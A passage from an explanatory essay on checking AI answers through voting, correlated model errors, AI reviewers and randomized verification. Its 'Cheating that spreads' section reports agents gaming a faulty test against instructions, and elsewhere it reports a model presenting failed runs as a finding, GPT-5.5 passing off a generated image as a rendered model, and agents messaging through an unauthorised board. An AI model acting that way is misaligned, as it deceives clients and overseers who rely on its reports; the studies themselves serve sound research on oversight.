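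Picking a different answer from the same samples can correct only some of a majority vote's errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that votes among 16 samples from three models were correct 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge of the 16 answers could not have found it in the other 57%.

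### Consistent and wrong

Many systems treat the share of matching samples as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 samples that 53 people had collected for a graduate course. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times, drawing the questions from GPQA and a mathematics competition. Answers with more agreement were more often correct, but the relationship was weak.

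The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate on the same questions, and 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. A smaller check on Anthropic's models gave mixed results, with 20% of highly consistent answers wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

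Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer, whatever its letter, every time on only 35% of questions. Its accuracy also seemed to fall, from 50% to 29%, though with 48 questions this could partly be chance. A model that favours a particular letter will keep giving the same answer if the options stay in the same order. If they are reordered for each sample, that letter stands for different answers, so the bias shows up as disagreement.

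Rewording a question exposes some stable mistakes but misses others. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked two leading models financial questions in several versions. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and 77.7% of those were identical in every version, so nearly half of all the errors would have produced no disagreement. Most of the models' consistent answers were still probably correct, since Bahuguna, who discusses this experiment, puts their accuracy at about nine in ten.

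A model's samples can be independent and still repeat the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from shared error in a test of rough numerical estimates. Suppose the true value is 1,000 but a model's estimates vary randomly around 3,000. In the test, such variations were almost uncorrelated between samples. Averaging removes them but leaves the error of 2,000 that all the samples share.

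Answers that share a prompt or random seed can also share errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, detected no tendency for particular questions to go right or wrong together when a model's answers were drawn separately. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a run used the same seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Someone who repeats a question should therefore at least change the seed each time.

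### Different models, the same wrong answer

A second model may not have the first one's fixed mistakes. To see how often it does, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option:

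| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The expected rates differ because most of the HuggingFace questions had ten options and the Helm questions had four. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have by choosing at random.

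Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture, or basic design, added about 8 points on HuggingFace. Even after allowing for company and architecture, the fitted formula predicts that two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average will match more often, by about 5 points on HuggingFace and 13 or 14 on Helm. Replacing two mediocre models with two good ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more likely to match.

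Four-option questions with a 20% error rate for each model show what this means for a user. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 4% of questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of those. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of questions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time:

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
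|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Same wrong answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Different answers | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 2.0% | 9.1% |

The last row is the "same wrong answer" rate divided by the total agreement rate, for example 7.2 / (72 + 7.2). In the correlated case, agreement still cuts the risk of error from 20% to about 9%, but a user who assumes independence will estimate the risk at less than a quarter of its true value.

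Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a single measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the options. In the example above it is 65.3%. The correlated pair agrees on 79.2% of questions, so its similarity is (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.40. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a near-tie counts differently from a firm choice.

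Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

CAPA assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, so if one is very tempting, two otherwise different models may both choose it and appear similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is. After the correction, the 38 models it tested on ten sets of questions still generally shared more wrong answers than expected. Part of this excess may arise because some questions are harder than others, which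 the correction does not account for.

Models agreed even more closely in other recent tests. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) covers three models answering questions about images. When two were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when their answers came from randomly matched questions. In the Colombian law tests described earlier, models that answered incorrectly chose the same option even more often. A majority vote among all 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* was correct on 84.3% of questions, a lower score than the best single model's, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

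### The effective number of votes

Correlation also limits what more models can add. Suppose n models have the same error rate p, and let r again be the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the variance of the share of models that are wrong on a question:

variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

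For independent models the last factor is 1. For correlated ones, the variance is the same as for a smaller number of independent models, namely

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Models | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

If the correlation between models is r, the effective number of independent votes never exceeds 1/r, however many models vote. At a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 2.5, and three models already reach two thirds of it.

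*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes.

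All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, that would be expected on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and an estimated 94% for nine independent models of the same quality. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if errors were independent. Two similar tests gave effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48, and in both the best single model beat the vote.

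Other estimates of this kind need more careful interpretation. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. That calculation uses the spread of the models' votes instead of their errors, so it may treat models as dependent when they agree because they are all correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models that forecast events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. But two forecasters who each give an event a 10% chance will both be off by 90 percentage points if it happens, even if they worked independently. This affects the figures for people too, but a fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

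The effective number also describes only how much the error rate varies from question to question, not how accurate the vote is or whether the wrong answers match. Comparing the answers of two models worth 1.3 votes can still expose most of their mistakes if their wrong answers tend to differ.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a mathematical model of voting on questions with two possible answers, in which errors have a shared cause as well as separate ones. As more language models join the vote, the error rate levels off above zero, at a point that depends on the shared cause. With the worked example's 20% error rate and correlation of 0.5 between errors, an unlimited number of models would reduce the error rate only to about 16.5%.

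### Does mixing models help?

The best evidence that a vote among different models can be more accurate than repeated sampling of one comes from Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*. Liu asked four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) to solve each problem once. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote among their answers was right 70.0% of the time. Sampling Qwen alone stopped improving accuracy after about eight attempts, and even 32 attempts reached only 43.3%.

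Part of that difference could come from adding stronger models to the group. Liu therefore also compared groups of equal size and average accuracy, and groups of different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. Different models' errors were also less correlated. The correlation averaged 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families.

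Liu and Kohli made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Kohli's finding that nine models were hardly better than one. Liu compared four models with repeated sampling of one, while Kohli compared nine models with the best of the nine. Liu also found that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models are very unequal. That probably also explains why Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that combining different models did much worse than repeatedly sampling one, since some of their models solved several times as many problems as others.

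The number of possible answers also affects how well voting works. Competition problems have numerical answers, so models that go wrong often reach different numbers, and the correct one can win with two votes out of four. Kohli's questions had only two or three possible answers, so wrong models were more likely to agree with each other.

Liu gives a formula for how often all n models make an identical error. Let θ be the chance that a model gets a particular question wrong, and s the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. Then

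rate of unanimous error = sⁿ × E[θⁿ],

where E again means the average over questions. The second factor extends Eckhardt and Lee's result for two programs to n models. The first depends strongly on how much wrong answers scatter. For four models, sⁿ is 0.66 if s is 0.9 but only 0.13 if s is 0.6.

The measured rates varied enormously between subjects:

| Questions | All four models give the same wrong answer | Unanimous answers that are correct |
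|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME, 2024 and 2025) | 0% | 100% |
| General mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

A user can therefore trust unanimous agreement on a mathematics problem far more than on a science question. In the science errors that Liu inspected, the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. Liu attributes the high rate on MMLU-Pro to its ten answer options, but wrong answers are more likely to match when there are fewer options, and GPQA, which has four, had a much lower rate. Shared mistakes, faulty answer keys or a problem with the grading seem more likely explanations.

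### Why models share mistakes

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, books and reference works, so many models can learn the same common mistake, much as the later logarithm tables inherited Vlacq's misprints. To test which kinds of mistake a model picks up, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained very small models on mathematical text that contained errors. The models favoured the correct version over a wrong one in 74.5% of pairs when the errors were random, but in only 47.2% when the same number of faulty steps followed a consistent wrong rule.

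A widespread misconception is therefore more likely to survive training than a collection of unrelated mistakes, and it also tends to lead several models to the same wrong answer. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how much of the correlation between large commercial models is due to shared misconceptions. To measure that, someone would have to train otherwise similar large models on separate collections of text.

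Training on another model's outputs could pass on its mistakes even more directly. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Models built separately would be unlikely to match so closely, but the figures cannot show whether one learned from the other or both came from the same earlier model. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit this problem, but a developer could still have trained its model on a competitor's outputs.

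Some evidence suggests that later training, which teaches models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, makes them more alike. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Ding suggests, without having tested it, that such training can make a model repeat one answer more often without making the answer more accurate. Changing the architecture may not reduce this similarity much, since Goel and colleagues saw little sign that models with an unusual design made more distinctive mistakes.

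Question difficulty seems to explain only a small part of why models make the same errors, although hard questions did cause shared errors among separately written programs and should do so even among unrelated models. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty explained about 7% of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one, or 14% with finer groups. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

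But a question that people find easy is still hard in Eckhardt and Lee's sense if it misleads nearly every language model. Kohli's result therefore makes human uncertainty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that some questions mislead mainly language models.

If the answer key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, a researcher who trusts the key will wrongly count an identical error. Suppose this happens on 3% of the questions in the worked example. The models then share a wrong answer on only 4.2% of the questions rather than 7.2%, and the chance that an agreed answer is wrong falls from 9.1% to 5.3%.

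Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, but the mistakes in the key remain. A growing share of their apparent errors are then correct answers marked wrong, and models agree on these because they are right. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), faulty questions and keys in some popular test sets outnumber the errors reported for leading models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the makers of later test sets had copied faulty keys unchanged from earlier ones.

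This matters more in some test sets than in others. On the image questions, the models unanimously contradicted the key 8.9% of the time, roughly the rate of labelling errors an earlier review had found in that set. In the test of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as doubtful, but removing them changed the models' average errors only slightly. *Physics* (2025) describes a check of 157 answers on which two models agreed with each other but not with the key. The checkers, who had already audited the key once, confirmed only six mistakes in it.

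Unanimous disagreement with an answer key is a reason to check the key, but not enough reason to change it. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious questions. Independent evidence contradicted one key, another question was ambiguous, and the third had the same wrong option twice.

### Making the votes more independent

Rewording the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it did little in Kohli's tests. New wording, a different order of labels and more randomness left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the vote's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Wang and colleagues had also found that varying the prompt helped much less than sampling many answers. With Google's LaMDA model, voting across three sets of prompts raised accuracy on school problems from 17.1% to 18.6%,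 while voting among 40 samples raised it to 27.7%.

Weighting the votes did not help much. When Kohli weighted each model's vote by its measured accuracy, the accuracy of the combined answer rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four tests, the reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the actual vote and a vote among models with independent errors. Removing a model sometimes helped more. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the vote's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

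Using models from different companies is an unreliable precaution against shared mistakes. In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers, and in the test of numerical estimates, models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing how the models write. They joined pairs of answers to open-ended questions and compressed them with ordinary file-compression software. The joined file shrinks more if the two answers share patterns.

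On separate multiple-choice tests, the fifth of model pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the fifth that differed least. Differences in meaning alone had almost no effect. The method needs no answer key, so a user could apply it before choosing which models to combine. But the relationship was fairly weak, and even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected.

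The most reliable choice is to measure the models' errors on questions similar to the user's own, with checked answers. A few hundred questions can be enough, since Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200. The same test shows whether one model is so much better than the others that voting would give worse answers than using that model alone.

A vote may keep most of its benefit without running every model. Liu tried a system that asked two models first and consulted the other two only if they disagreed. On the general mathematics problems, it matched the full vote's 95.6% accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. However, if the first two models make the same mistake, the system accepts their answer without asking the others.

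## AI reviewers and agents that see each other's work

Voting only works when answers can match. Two good legal opinions or two correct programs seldom have the same wording, so users often ask a second model to check the first one's work for mistakes. This reviewer sees the work it is checking, whereas Maskelyne's second computer was supposed to do the calculation without seeing the first computer's sheet.

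A reviewer that sees the answer can point to the line where a minus sign is missing, and it can judge an essay that has no single right answer. The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen beforehand. A reviewer shown a plausible answer may follow its reasoning and accept it, even if it would have reached a different answer alone.

The two models from the last section's example can show what anchoring costs. Each gets 20% of four-option questions wrong, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If the second model answers separately, it matches 90% of the first one's right answers and 36% of its wrong ones. Now suppose it sees the first answer, accepts it without a real check some of the time, and otherwise solves the question itself and accepts the answer only if the two match:

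| Review | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Always solves the question itself | 90% | 36% | 9.1% |
| Accepts 30% without checking | 93% | 55% | 12.9% |
| Accepts 70% without checking | 97% | 81% | 17.2% |

The reviewer most anchored to the answers it sees also approves the most of them, so a user who judged the work by its approval rate would think the work had improved. Having the reviewer write its own answer before it sees the other one removes the anchor. But the reviewer then has to repeat the whole computation independently, and this method is little use for checking an essay.

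### Reviewers accept the mistakes they would make

Goel and colleagues, who developed the similarity measure CAPA, also tested whether reviewers favour models that resemble them. Nine reviewer models, working without an answer key, marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The researchers measured each model's real accuracy using the same questions in multiple-choice form.

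Every reviewer gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version, 41% to 51%. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this arose because accurate models resemble each other, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. Excluding a reviewer's own answers is therefore not enough to make a ranking fair.

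A reviewer can produce this pattern without favouritism. If it solves each question and approves the answers that match its own, it will approve about 79% of the answers from the correlated model in the example above but only 65% from an independent model, although both models are right 80% of the time. The approval rates differ because the reviewer cannot recognise a mistake that it would have made too.

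Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much review improves answers. They had 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families solve nine sets of problems and mark solutions as correct or incorrect. Their main measure was

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

In the table above, the gain is 10.9 percentage points for the reviewer that always solves the question and 2.8 for the most anchored one. The reviewer's accuracy would be a poor substitute for this measure. A reviewer that approves everything is right 80% of the time here but produces no gain. One that accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones is right only 75% of the time, but 92% of the answers it accepts are right.

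Review helped most when the reviewer came from a different model family and least when it was the same model that wrote the answer. More accurate models were somewhat better at improving other families' answers but no better at improving their own. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but this isn't necessarily self-preference. A strong model gets the easy problems right, so its remaining mistakes are on hard problems, where any reviewer would struggle. A fairer test would compare how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

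Some models had also already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has just checked for mistakes will probably find few more by checking again.

Verifier gain can overestimate how much accuracy improves when rejected answers are replaced. Suppose a model always gets the same 80% of problems right and the other 20% wrong. When the reviewer rejects a wrong answer, the model produces another wrong one, until eventually the reviewer accepts one, so the final accuracy is still 80%. In tests with up to ten attempts, verifier gain did predict which pairs of models would improve most, so the models' mistakes must have varied to some extent between attempts. For problems that a model gets wrong every time,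 the user needs a different solver as well as a reviewer.

### Preferring one's own work

When an AI reviewer compares two answers, it may choose the one it wrote. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses several explanations for this. The model's own answer may really be better, or its wording may be more familiar. The model may also favor a certain style, both when it writes and when it judges. Earlier research found some bias even after controlling for quality, but had not tested these causes separately.

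Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, ruled out the first explanation by using pairs of answers of equal quality. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they tested 20 models and found that more capable models did not show less bias and sometimes showed more.

The bias also varies a great deal between models. *UDA* (2025) compared each model's ratings of its own answers with other models' ratings of them. On one set of questions the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own work. Hiding who wrote each answer is a sensible precaution, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels can bias a judgement in either direction. But the answer's style is still visible, and *UDA* cites research in which large models favoured their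 own answers more when the authors were anonymous.

This bias would matter less if the models' own work were reliably good. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that an author can easily miss. It ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer that checked only whether the report matched the data would have found nothing wrong.

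Self-preference seems to matter less when the standard is clear. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models write texts under explicit requirements. The models then had to accept or reject edits after a program confirmed that the draft broke a requirement and that the edit fixed it. They showed little or no tendency to defend their own drafts. This result is reassuring, but it applies to requirements that a program can check, which hardly need an AI reviewer.

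### Cheating that spreads

Many AI agents now work in groups and read one another's work as they go. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when some of that work is dishonest. The 17 experiments used six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong value, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that cheated made its program return the wrong value.

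Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the record. In a live team, accepted cheats appear mostly on problems where cheating is easy or tempting, and other agents are then more likely to cheat on those problems anyway. Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by planting a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record:

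| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably came from a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

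Part of the effect looks like anchoring. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying who had written it, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. The example gave them a way to pass the test, which every correct solution they could find had failed. A label of approval made much more difference in teams. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied a method they knew had brought a penalty.

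Rejecting cheats from the start also failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) cheated themselves. The rate was 7% for agents working alone in a separate experiment with the same model. Even with the cheats rejected, the record still showed other agents how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

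Cheating carried over to new work to some extent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

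Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, though Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. About 80% of the agents in the study ran gpt-5.6-luna. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore show how readily cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

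These cheats are particularly hard to catch by comparing answers. Agents that cheat on the same faulty test all return the same wrong value, so a majority vote will favour them. Keech and Robbins were caught because their tables were too similar, but the agents that cheated in Vaid's first experiment all wrote their own code, so their programs could look like separate work.

Agents told to work separately may communicate anyway. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

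### Discussing first or answering first

Agents can exchange views before they answer, or answer separately and compare afterwards. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each would be right 80% of the time, independently of the others. In the second column below, the first agent announces its answer. Each of the others adopts that answer half the time and otherwise works out its own:

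| Result | Separate answers | First answer announced |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| All three agree | 52% | 72% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 1.5% | 10% |

When agents see the first answer before giving their own, they agree more often, but their agreement is a less reliable sign that the answer is correct. Three such votes give the user little more accuracy than one agent would, and the user sees fewer of the disagreements that would have prompted a check.

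Discussion can improve accuracy if agents that are right persuade others more often than agents that are wrong. Two independent agents with 80% accuracy disagree on 32% of questions. If the one that is right persuades the other in 90% of these cases, the pair ends up right on 92.8% of all questions (the 64% where both start out right, plus 28.8%). At 50%, the pair is no more accurate than one agent, and at 30%, its accuracy falls to 73.6%. On the 4% of questions where both start out wrong, they already agree, so there is no disagreement to discuss.

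Vaid's experiments provide some evidence on whether agents follow a cheater or an honest agent who warns them. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat. When the cheater recommended the method in the team chat, 53 did. When an honest agent instead posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 did. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

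Other agents can check a warning like this by reading the problem and seeing that the expected value is wrong. The warning is less effective once the system has endorsed the mistake. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record marked it "accepted". Putting a note about the fault in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect, as 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

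Even honest work can push a group towards a wrong answer. When agents saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The failures were evidence that the test was broken, but some agents apparently took them as a reason to try something else.

The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that exchange between agents should work better in some subjects than in others. Review improved answers most in mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow an argument and find the faulty step. It helped less with factual questions, because recognising a wrong fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling the right one. An agent that has misremembered a date gains little from seeing another agent confidently state a different one, unless one of them can cite a source.

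Agents can keep much of the benefit of both methods by answering separately first and then discussing only their disagreements. Where their answers differ, at least one agent is wrong, and the discussion may settle which one. The user should save the first answers and judge the strength of the agreement by those, because agreement among agents that have changed their answers to match has the same weakness as Prony's reconciled manuscripts.

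This order is impractical when each agent has to build on another's work, as in most large programming projects. For such teams, Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, circulating warnings before that happens, and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed.

### Why people use AI reviewers anyway

People are slow and expensive reviewers, and no team of people could read everything that large groups of agents produce. Vaid's study relied on AI review. A simple program flagged possible cheats, then language models read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest, without knowing which condition each agent had been in. The models confirmed only 78% of the flags in the first experiment, which exposed a large fault in the program. After Vaid revised it, they confirmed more than 99% in the next six experiments. This kind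 of review does not rule out mistakes that the program and the models share.

A reviewer can also be useful when it runs the same model as the agents it reviews. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats ran gpt-5.6-luna, as did the agents that later copied the cheats. Its task was simpler than reviewing difficult science answers, since it only had to notice that code broke a stated rule. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have caught the cheats, so a full assessment requires knowing what share of legitimate code it rejected.

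The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes using a critic to review agents' work on real freelance projects, such as floor plans and advertisements. Agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so a separate critic opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent them back for revision until it approved the work or the project's budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 for the agent and critic together. The Center reports that the critic improved the results but does not say by how much.

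The Center had less success with an automated judge meant to replace its human evaluators. It tuned the judge on four older models and then applied it to two new ones. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25%. Even if the judge approved every project that people did, at least 65% of its approvals were wrong. For Claude Opus 4.8, at least 56% were wrong.

Some of the work was deceptive in ways that took skill to detect. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A reviewer had to open the 3D model to notice. An AI reviewer that is as poor at using design software as the agent it reviews may look only at the picture. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it was good enough to compare them, but not to decide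 whether a client should pay for the work.

A mediocre reviewer can also help a specialist choose which answers to read. The reviewer in the first table that accepts 30% of answers without checking rejects about 15% of all answers, and about 62% of those rejections are real errors. A specialist who reads only the rejected answers will find 45% of the errors, three times as many as by reading the same number of answers at random, but will miss the 55% that the reviewer approved.

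## Checks that do not repeat the work

A difference check can find a wrong entry in a table of cubes without recalculating the cube, because it tests a property that every correct table must have. Users can check some answers from programs and AI models in a similar way, without a second worker, whose mistakes might match the first one's.

### Testing a matrix product with coin tosses

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. To find an entry of the product AB, a program multiplies a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adds up the results. Suppose it has to multiply these two, where each inner bracket is a row:

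A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

It returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 52]]. The last entry is wrong, since 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that catches such errors without multiplying the two matrices. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C and writes down a 0 or a 1, which gives a list of numbers, or vector, r. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the correct product, the two must be equal. In this example there are four possible vectors:

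| Vector r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 52) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 95) | Yes |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column by zero. A vector chosen by coin tosses catches the error half the time, so the probability that k rounds with fresh tosses all miss it is 2^−k, or 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds.

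No wrong product is harder to catch than this one, because a round misses any wrong product at most half the time. If an entry is off by d and the coins for all the other columns have already been tossed, changing the coin for its column from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row by d. At most one of the two outcomes can therefore make the gap zero, however many other entries are wrong.

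The test also takes little computation. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while a round of the test takes at most three million. Twenty rounds take at most 60 million and miss an error less than one time in a million.

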